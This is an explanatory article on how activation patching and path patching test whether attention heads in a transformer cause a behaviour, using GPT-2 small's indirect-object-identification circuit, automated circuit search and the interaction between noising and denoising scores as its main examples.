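# Do the components of a transformer circuit cause its behaviour? Testing with path patching and set overlap

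## What it means to say that a set of attention heads causes a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. A common finding is that a few parts of a model produce a particular behaviour, and researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. One much-studied circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019, that together complete a sentence with the right person's name. Whether those heads cause the completion depends on what a head is, how its output reaches the model's answer, and what "cause" can mean for one part of a computation.

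### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a "query", compares it with the "key" at that position and every earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights. It then takes a weighted sum of the "values" at those positions and writes the result at the current position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token. An MLP transforms the information already at each position without drawing on other positions.

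Neither kind of component overwrites anything. Each adds its output to a running total, kept separately for every position, that researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as an equation, which in words is:

*residual stream after layer n = embedding + all attention outputs up to layer n + all MLP outputs up to layer n*

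After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. The matrix step is linear, so the logits themselves split into a sum with one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show. (The split is exact only if one treats a rescaling step, layer normalisation, as fixed for the prompt in question.)

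The same additive structure lets us draw the model as a graph. Each component's input is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the components before it, so the graph has a node for each component and an arrow from it to every later component that receives its output. The arrows never form a loop. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and, in more detailed accounts, some of the arrows.

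Causal claims about heads are hard to check because a head can affect the answer along many routes through the graph. A head in layer 3 can affect the logits directly, or it can change the input to a head in layer 7, which changes the input to a head in layer 9, and so on. At each of the 12 layers, a route from the embedding to the logits can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip the layer. With 13 options per layer, there are 13^12, or about 23 trillion, routes before counting MLPs or token positions.

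### The IOI task and its circuit

The 26 heads come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". A simple rule finds the answer by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names.

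They scored the model mainly by logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model rates Mary as more likely. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of *d* makes Mary *e* to the power *d* times as probable as John. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which for a single prompt would mean odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Logit difference compares only the two names, so it does not measure changes in the probability of other words. Those words received a good deal of the probability, since the right name averaged only 49%.

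To find out where in the model the name gets chosen, researchers compare a run on the clean prompt, the one about Mary and John, with a run on a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but lacks the information the task needs. Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by filling the three name slots with different, unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John appears, so the logit difference between Mary and John should average near zero.

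One could also corrupt the prompt by keeping Mary and John where they are and having Mary give the drink. The right answer is then "John", and the original logit difference should change sign. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several such variants of the IOI prompt and the property that each one traces. They note that comparing two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them, so the choice of corruption matters. A component that detects that a name comes next does the same thing on both prompts, so the comparison will miss it even if the model relies on it heavily.

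Wang and colleagues sorted their heads into seven groups by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a method that swaps signals along chosen routes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
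| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
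| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%. This is lower because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head in the circuit performs its function only at particular positions.

The list of heads does not have sharp boundaries. For the backup group, the researchers kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another group, a choice they call arbitrary. They also describe three of the earlier heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) as "fuzzy" members of their groups, because these heads also attend to other tokens. The heads also depend on the MLPs, all of which the researchers left in place. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the average logit difference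 fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The claim that these 26 heads perform the task therefore means that they perform it with the MLPs in place.

The list also describes only one model, GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found all the same kinds of head. But the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model give the right answer, whereas the two negative heads in GPT-2 small reduce the logit difference.

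### Total, direct and indirect effect

Causal work on neural networks mostly starts from a counterfactual idea of cause, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces to the philosopher David Lewis. One event causally depends on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. An attention head complicates this a little because the prompt determines the head's output, which then influences the answer. This makes the head a mediator, which is a component through which a change in the input affects the output.

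The standard illustration comes from medicine. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. Aspirin is the mediator. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 of 100 patients recover without the drug and 70 with it. Three quantities then need separating:

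- The total effect is the whole change from giving the drug: 70 − 40 = 30 recoveries.
- The direct effect is the part that bypasses aspirin. Give everyone the drug, but hold each patient to the aspirin they would have taken without it. If 60 recover, the direct effect is 60 − 40 = 20.
- The indirect effect is the part that runs through aspirin. Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. If 45 recover, the indirect effect is 45 − 40 = 5.

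The direct and indirect effects add up to 25, not 30. The other five recoveries happen only when patients take the drug and aspirin together, and neither experiment gives them both. Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, but its direct effect is zero.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a single real patient, since the same person cannot be both treated and untreated. But researchers can run a language model on the same sentence repeatedly and set any internal value by hand. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias, with single neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14.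 Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To find a single neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

In the IOI task, the treatment is the switch from the clean to the corrupted prompt, the mediator is the output of, say, head 9.9, and the outcome is the logit difference. We measure the indirect effect through 9.9 by running the clean prompt with only that head's output set to its value on the corrupted prompt. We measure the direct effect by running the corrupted prompt with 9.9's output held at its value on the clean prompt.

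Circuit papers confusingly use the same terms for effects that start from a head rather than from the prompt. Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" for a head's influence on the logits that passes through no other head, and "indirect effect" for the influence that passes through later heads. An S-inhibition head affects the logits mostly indirectly in this sense, by changing where the name movers attend.

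### Necessity and sufficiency

Lewis's definition has two halves, and interpretability researchers test them separately. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice both are matters of degree, since an intervention usually removes or restores part of the logit difference.

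To test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, one usually starts from a clean run, corrupts the component's signal and checks whether the behaviour breaks. To test whether it is sufficient, one starts from a corrupted run, restores the component's clean signal and checks whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and they explain why with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, then A is necessary but not sufficient. Corrupting A breaks the output, but restoring A in a corrupted run does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, then A is sufficient but not necessary. Restoring A brings the output back, but corrupting A in a clean run does no harm, because B still produces the output.

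Something close to the either-or case occurs in the IOI circuit. The three name movers are the heads that most strongly raise the logit of the correct name. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, including the backup name movers, had compensated for nearly all of the loss. On a strict reading, the name movers are not necessary for the task, but they still contribute to it in a normal run. When a model has backup components, showing that a head is not necessary is therefore only weak evidence that it does nothing.

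Passing a sufficiency test does not show that a late component worked out the answer, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, its clean output already contains the work of everything before it. Patching the name movers' clean outputs into a corrupted run may well restore "Mary", but in the clean run the S-inhibition heads, and the heads that feed them, had already determined which name to copy. The test shows only that the restored signal is enough to bring back the answer.

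All of these tests require intervening in the model. A much easier way to judge a set of heads is to look them up in the published circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* has become a common reference for this, and reports of new methods often give both kinds of evidence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), for example, reports that an automatic search found nine heads, that all nine belong to the 26, and that the nine are enough to complete the IOI task. Checking the nine against the 26 only requires comparing two lists, not running the model. The claim that the nine are enough is about what the model does under intervention, so its truth doesn't depend on the published list.

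Whether a set of heads matches a known list and whether it causes the behaviour are separate questions. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores statistics about each component of a model and retrieves components in response to plain-language queries. The system retrieved 30 heads from GPT-2 small, including five of the seven on the paper's reference list for the IOI task. This result measures the match with the list, but to learn whether the 30 heads cause the behaviour, one has to intervene on them and measure the logit difference.

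## How path patching works, step by step

Path patching is a refinement of activation patching, a simpler experiment that swaps a component's whole output.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment takes three runs of the model, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, sets out in this order:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the chosen component's output.
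2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model on one of the two prompts again, but replace the component's output with the one saved from the other prompt. Let every later component respond, and read off the logit difference.

The prompts need the same number of tokens, because a head has a separate output at each position and each output is swapped with the one at the matching position. A head can also be patched at only some positions, which changes what the result means. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When patching a head at the words that differed between the prompts had a large effect, they took this as a sign that the head reads that information. They took a large effect at the token just before the model makes a choice as a sign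 that the head helps to make the choice.

The third run can go in either direction. Noising, the test of necessity, puts the corrupted output into a clean run, and denoising, the test of sufficiency, puts the clean output into a corrupted run. Because some prompts produce larger logit differences (LD) than others, researchers usually divide the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

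*denoising: fraction restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)*

*noising: fraction lost = (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)*

For both the fraction restored and the fraction lost, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the other run's value. Papers report the noising result differently. Some call the noising result the fraction restored too, meaning the share of the gap that the patched component accounts for. Nguyen and colleagues report what remains after noising, which is 1 minus the fraction lost, so a low "necessity" score in their tables marks a necessary head.

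These fractions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Noising a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference and gives a negative fraction lost. A patch can also change the logit difference by more than the gap, which gives a fraction above 1. The fractions become unstable when the gap is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise, so Nguyen and colleagues discarded every prompt pair with a gap below 0.5. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, the corrupted inputs had a higher average logit difference than the clean ones. This made the denominator negative, so a negative score in that paper means that the patch raised the logit difference.

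### Restricting the swap to one route

Activation patching measures a head's combined effect along all its routes. If corrupting head 7.9, an S-inhibition head, lowers the logit difference on the IOI task, the test does not show whether 7.9 acted on the logits directly, through the name mover 9.9, or through a layer 8 head that influences 9.9. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish these possibilities.

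The experimenter chooses a sender and a receiver. In their version the sender is always an attention head. The receiver is one of the inputs to a later head (its query, key or value) or the final state of the residual stream. With 7.9 as the sender and the query of 9.9 as the receiver, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save all activations.
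3. Run the clean prompt again with 7.9's output replaced by its corrupted version. Freeze every other head, which means forcing it to give the output it gave in run 2. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from the altered residual stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more. This time 7.9 behaves normally, and the only change is that 9.9 receives the query recorded in run 3. Let everything after 9.9 respond, and compare the logit difference with that of run 2.

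The freezing in run 3 isolates the route by stopping the heads in layer 8 from reacting to the change in 7.9 and passing it on to 9.9. Run 4 then measures how much the altered query affects the answer. If the receiver is the final residual stream, run 4 only computes the logits, and the result is the head's direct effect on them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs.

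They did not freeze the MLPs or the layer normalisation in run 3, so the "direct" route from head 7.9 to head 9.9 includes signals that pass through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8. This suits a study of attention heads, but the effect attributed to a head includes any effect its output has through those MLPs.

If one treats each MLP as a component of its own, the route shrinks to a single arrow in the model's graph, usually called an edge. Patching an edge is simple, because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To patch the edge from *u* to *v*, subtract *u*'s clean output from *v*'s input and add *u*'s corrupted output, leaving the input of every other component to be computed as usual. The effect of the edge is then:

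*noising: LD(clean run) − LD(clean run in which only v receives u's corrupted output)*

*denoising: LD(corrupted run in which only v receives u's clean output) − LD(corrupted run)*

Dividing either by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs turns it into a fraction.

### A worked example

A hypothetical linear model has two heads, A and B. On the clean prompt, A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 through B, which only passes on A's output. The rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 4. On the corrupted prompt, all these contributions are 0.

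| Corrupted signal put into the clean run | A directly | A through B | Rest | Logit difference | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% |
| A's output, everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| A's output, to the logits only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| A's output, to B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The second row shows the result of activation patching, and the third and fourth rows show the results of path patching. Patching A's routes separately lowers the logit difference by 1 and 2, which add up to the drop of 3 from patching A everywhere. Denoising gives the same fractions, because putting A's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, and doing so along each route separately raises it by 1 and 2.

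Activation-patching scores for different heads do not add up in this way, even in a linear model. Patching B's whole output gives a score of 2. Adding the 3 for A and the 1 for the rest gives 6, which exceeds the total gap of 4 because both heads' scores include the signal that runs from A through B. Summing the scores of several heads can therefore exaggerate how much of the behaviour they explain.

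Noising and denoising often disagree in GPT-2 because the model is not linear and a head's effect depends on the state of the other heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures this dependence for the IOI circuit.

### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for the circuit's components. They began with the logits as the receiver and tried each head at the last position of the prompt as the sender. Corrupting the path to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for three heads, which they called name movers, and greatly increased it for two others, which they called negative name movers.

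The researchers next looked for what controls the name movers. Of a head's three inputs (queries, keys and values), they tested only the queries, because the name movers' values seemed just to copy the name, and their keys at "Mary" come from so early in the sentence that they probably hold little information about the task. Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, had a marked effect through the queries. When the researchers corrupted all four routes at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

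The S-inhibition heads then became the receivers. Effects were largest through their values, where the strongest senders at the second "John" were two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching through the keys identified the three "fuzzy" heads, and no head had a significant effect through the queries. The last step used the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" as receivers and identified the previous-token heads.

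Each step of this search looks only for heads that influence the receivers chosen so far, so it can miss an important head whose influence passes through an untested input. The search missed the backup name movers until the researchers disabled the regular name movers and repeated the first step.

Path patching also does not reveal what information a signal carries. To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues went back to activation patching and replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts. They let the later heads' outputs change in response, because the name movers and negative name movers influence one another. The logit difference was 3.55 with the original signal. It fell to −0.99 when the signal carried the wrong position for the repeated name, but only to 2.45 when the position was right and the name was random. The S-inhibition heads therefore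 seem to steer the name movers away from a position in the sentence more than from a particular name.

### Testing any set of routes

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of routes from input to output, in any network that can be drawn as a graph. For them, a hypothesis is a list of the routes that matter. To test it, they send the original input along the listed routes and a different input along all the others. If the list is right, the output should hardly change. They therefore patch the parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, whereas Wang and colleagues patched the part whose importance they wanted to measure.

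In the worked example, A feeds both B and the logits, and a hypothesis might list only one of those routes. A would then need a clean output for one route and a corrupted output for the other, but it can't have both at once. Path patching therefore copies A, so that B and the logits each have their own version, and continues copying back to the input until every route starts from its own copy of the input. Each input copy can then hold either the clean or the corrupted prompt.

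The score is the average unexplained effect, meaning how far the output moves, on average, when the unlisted routes carry the other input. Dividing by the effect of changing the input on all routes gives

*proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)*

In the worked example, we test the hypothesis that only A's two routes matter by leaving the rest of the model corrupted. The logit difference is then 3 instead of 4, so the hypothesis explains 75% of the original difference.

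Path patching has been tested on induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, one head marks each token with the token that came before it, and a second, the induction head, uses those marks to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed. This account identified the right heads, but in a small two-layer model without MLPs, its routes explained only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. Adding routes through other first-layer heads that read a token at its own position raised this to 48.6%, and also allowing matches over several tokens raised it to 55.2%. The remaining errors suggested that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of any token that has already appeared, whether or not the sequence repeats. Adding routes for this effect raised the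 figure to 73.5%.

An incomplete list can still get a high score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if several identical components determine the output by majority vote, a hypothesis that lists only a bare majority of them scores 100%.

They also compared swapping in a signal from a real prompt with adding random noise. Their prompts had the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with various numbers, and GPT-2 small continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Noise in the input lowered this rate to 82.5% through its effect on head 5.6, and to 83.9% through head 6.1. Giving either head the signal from a prompt with a different number left the rate at about 88%. These heads probably detect that a number is present without passing on which one, so noise disrupts the detection but a different number does not. If so, the two heads can be left out of an explanation of how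 the model uses the size of the number, but not out of an explanation of why it predicts a number at all.

### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers. Counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately gives 28,512 edges, excluding those that involve MLPs. That is far too many to test by hand.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a search that applies the edge test repeatedly. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the search works backwards from the output and prunes edges whose effect falls below a threshold. At each component, ACDC replaces the signal on an incoming edge with the corrupted one. If the output changes by less than the threshold, ACDC removes the edge and leaves its signal corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it keeps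 the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

The result can depend on the order in which edges are tested. If two edges carry the same information, removing one does little harm because the other still works, but the other then looks essential. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, add that such automated searches can give noisy circuits and can leave out components that lower the right answer's score, like the negative name movers.

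ACDC still needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the cost as two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. The backward pass is the computation that training uses to find out how a small change anywhere in the network would alter the output. It yields a gradient for each component's input, and the estimate for an edge from *u* to *v* is

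*(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of LD with respect to v's input)*

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean run. In the linear example above it would be exact. Attention is far from linear, though, and the error can be large. Suppose that a name mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" and that its match score for "Mary" is 5 points higher on the clean prompt and 5 points lower on the corrupted one. (The numbers are invented.) The softmax then gives "Mary" 99.3% of the attention on the clean prompt and 0.7% on the corrupted one, so a real patch of the match scores takes away 98.7 percentage points. But at the clean end the curve is almost flat. Its slope there is 0.66 percentage points per point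 of score, and multiplying by the change of 10 predicts a loss of just 6.6. A decisive edge can look unimportant because the head is so sure of its choice.

A variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, five points at score gaps of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 give an average slope of 9.9 and a predicted loss of 99 percentage points. Each point requires a backward pass. The result is still an estimate, so it is sensible to use it to shortlist edges and then patch those edges to measure their actual effects.

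Andersen and colleagues also save computation by removing heads before the search begins. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, first scores each head by the size of its weights and activations, a technique borrowed from work on shrinking models. Using this score alone tends to discard heads that act only on particular inputs, such as induction heads, so the researchers add a second score based on how much the activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. They remove the heads that score low on both, 56% on average, and run an automated version of path patching on the rest.

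They tested this on five tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The method needed 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations than path patching on all heads. The paper calls this a speed-up of about 60% to 93%, but those percentages are the share of computation saved. The circuits it found reproduced 70.4% of the full model's logit difference on average. The paper gives an average of 76.0% for ordinary path patching, though its results for the individual models and tasks average 74.6%.

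The results behind these averages vary a lot. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the accelerated search kept 19 heads and the full search kept 21, with 18 in common. Yet the accelerated search's circuit reproduced 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search's circuit. In GPT-2 large, the accelerated search found fewer than half of the full search's 193 heads, and performance fell from 93% to 68%. Across all models and tasks, it found about 64% of the heads from the full search.

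The automated full search saves the researcher from judging each head, but its result still depends on two thresholds that someone has to choose. The search keeps a head if its effect differs from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations and if at least one head's effect exceeds a minimum. Depending on the thresholds, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had from 13 to 115 heads and reproduced between 27% and 114% of the logit difference.

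### Letting the other heads respond

Nguyen and colleagues use a version of path patching that freezes nothing. They run the clean prompt with the sender's output corrupted, let every later component recompute, and record the receiver's output. Then they insert only that output into a second clean run. The result, which they call a total-effect score, includes every route from the sender to the receiver.

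The total-effect version can give a different answer from the original method. Suppose that A influences B only through a third head, C, which lies between them. The original method freezes C at its clean output, so B's input does not change and the effect of A on B is zero. In the total-effect version, C passes the change on, and A and B appear connected. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, information about the conditions of a rule travels from head 2 of layer 10 to head 23 of layer 14. Heads in the three layers between them may well relay it. The researchers acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the arrows in their diagrams as causal dependencies, which may not be direct.

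They also warn that the receiver's own influence on the answer limits the score. Even if a sender completely controls a receiver, the pair will score low if the receiver has little effect on the answer. The strongest arrows therefore tend to point at the heads that already had large effects.

### Papers that use the name differently

Some papers call activation patching "path patching". The clearest case is *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, which defines path patching as recording a head's output on the clean input and substituting it into the corrupted run while all other components process the corrupted input. The paper reports the fraction restored as the head's "direct effect". But later heads respond to the substituted output, so the number also includes effects through all the indirect routes. In the worked example, this procedure would give A a "direct effect"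 of 75%, when the true figure is 25%. The paper also reports a "path effect" between pairs of heads, which measures how much the target head's output changes when the source head's clean output is substituted, but does not measure whether that change affects the classification.

Chouman and colleagues use the term in a similar way for a test of GPT-2's layers. They replace the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer with those from the corrupted prompt and measure the effect on the logit difference, without naming a receiver. They call the result the fraction "restored", though that word fits denoising better than the noising they describe. The looser usage has some basis, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat patching a whole component as the simplest case of their method. But the layer test doesn't measure the same thing as Wang and colleagues' procedure.

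You can usually tell from the methods section which procedure a paper used. A description of path patching in the narrow sense identifies both a sender and a receiver, and lists the components the experimenters froze. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), a study of how models keep track of changing facts in a text, makes the receiver explicit by distinguishing "V-patching", which replaces the value input of a receiving head, from "Q-patching", which replaces the query input. If the description includes a receiver but no freezing, the score probably resembles Nguyen and colleagues' total effect. If it includes only taking a head's activation from the other prompt and then letting the model continue running, the experiment is activation patching, regardless of the name used in the paper.

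## What a patching score measures when heads interact

A head's patching score can depend heavily on which run receives the patch. Putting the clean output of head 9.9, one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit, into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head in GPT-2 small. Putting its corrupted output into a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, and eleven heads have a larger effect. These figures come from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Sankaran Vaidyanathan and four colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November. They attribute the gap to interactions, since a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and that differs between the two runs.

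### Two scores from four runs

The paper takes its terms from epidemiology. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the result of denoising, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of noising:

*PIE = LD(corrupted run with the head's clean output) − LD(corrupted run)*

*NIE = LD(clean run) − LD(clean run with the head's corrupted output)*

The interaction term (INT) is the difference between them, so NIE = PIE + INT. Written out, it uses all four runs:

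*INT = LD(clean) − LD(corrupted, head clean) − LD(clean, head corrupted) + LD(corrupted)*

Pearl's drug example already contained such a term. In its invented numbers, the extra aspirin adds 45 − 40 = 5 recoveries without the drug (the PIE) and 70 − 60 = 10 with it (the NIE). The INT is the difference, 10 − 5 = 5, which counts the recoveries that need both the drug and the extra aspirin. The names can mislead, because Pearl's own "natural indirect effect" is what is called the PIE here. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, points this out and keeps the two names only to distinguish the directions of patching.

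The logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to separate necessity from sufficiency show what the sign of INT can mean. Let the output be 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and patch only A:

| How A and B combine | Clean run | Clean, A corrupted | Corrupted, A clean | Corrupted run | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
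| The output needs both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising gives both members of an OR gate a score of zero, and denoising does the same to both members of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version for circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and sums. Both methods recover complete sums, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. A search that patches one component at a time in one direction therefore cannot recover complete gates of one type, even if it is run on more prompts.

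### Why heads interact at all

Every head has a bypass, which is everything in the residual stream except that head's own output. For a head in layer 7, the bypass includes the outputs of all earlier layers and of the other 11 heads in layer 7. It carries clean information when noising changes the head's output, and corrupted information when denoising does.

Later layers receive only *z*, the sum of the head's output and the bypass. If the rest of the model were affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), a given change in the head's output would move the logit difference by the same amount whatever the bypass carried, so the INT would be zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the head and the bypass each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the rest of the model computes 3*z* + 1, the clean run gives 7, the corrupted run gives 1 and both patched runs give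 4, so the PIE and NIE are both 3. If it computes *z*², the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run gives 0 and both patched runs give 1, so the PIE is 1, the NIE is 3 and the INT is 2.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that this holds for any smooth function:

*INT = (change in the head's output) · (average curvature) · (change in the bypass)*

The curvature is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The interaction is small if the head output or the bypass is nearly the same for both prompts, or if the later layers respond almost linearly over that parallelogram.

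Noising and denoising should nearly agree when path patching changes only a head's direct route to the logits and freezes every other component, including the MLPs, because the final layer normalisation is then the only nonlinear step left. They can disagree more on longer routes, which pass through an MLP or the softmax of a later head, because either can make the response strongly nonlinear.

### The IOI circuit scored in both directions

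To measure the size of these interactions, the researchers scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner but replaced all the names, as in Wang and colleagues' study. That study knocked out heads by replacing their output with its average over many corrupted prompts. No single prompt produces that average, so there is no matching denoising run, and PIE and INT are undefined. The new study therefore used the output from one corrupted prompt.

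The table lists selected heads, with their ranks among all 144 in brackets. The ranking is signed, so heads that lower the right answer's score come last.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
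| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

The name movers look like members of an OR gate. Their clean output carries "Mary", so inserting it into a corrupted run has a large effect. Corrupting one of them in a clean run has little effect, because the rest of the model adjusts. Corrupting head 9.6, one of the three best known in the circuit, even *raises* the logit difference by 0.473, because the adjustment more than makes up for the loss. Anyone who ranked heads by noising alone would conclude that 9.6 works against the task.

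The heads that detect the repeated name behave like inputs to an AND gate because the corrupted prompt contains Alice and Bob instead of Mary and John. The heads' signal indicates which position the name movers should avoid, but directing the name movers to the right position cannot make them copy "Mary" if that name isn't in the prompt.

Which circuit heads rank in the top 26 depends on whether the ranking uses noising or denoising. By the published ranks, the noising list contains 19 of the 26 circuit heads. It leaves out head 9.6, four of the backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The denoising list contains only 14. It leaves out the S-inhibition head 8.6, every duplicate-token and previous-token head, three of the four induction heads, one backup name mover and the negative name movers. Ranking by absolute size would bring the negative name movers back into both lists.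 Among the 26 circuit heads, the two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

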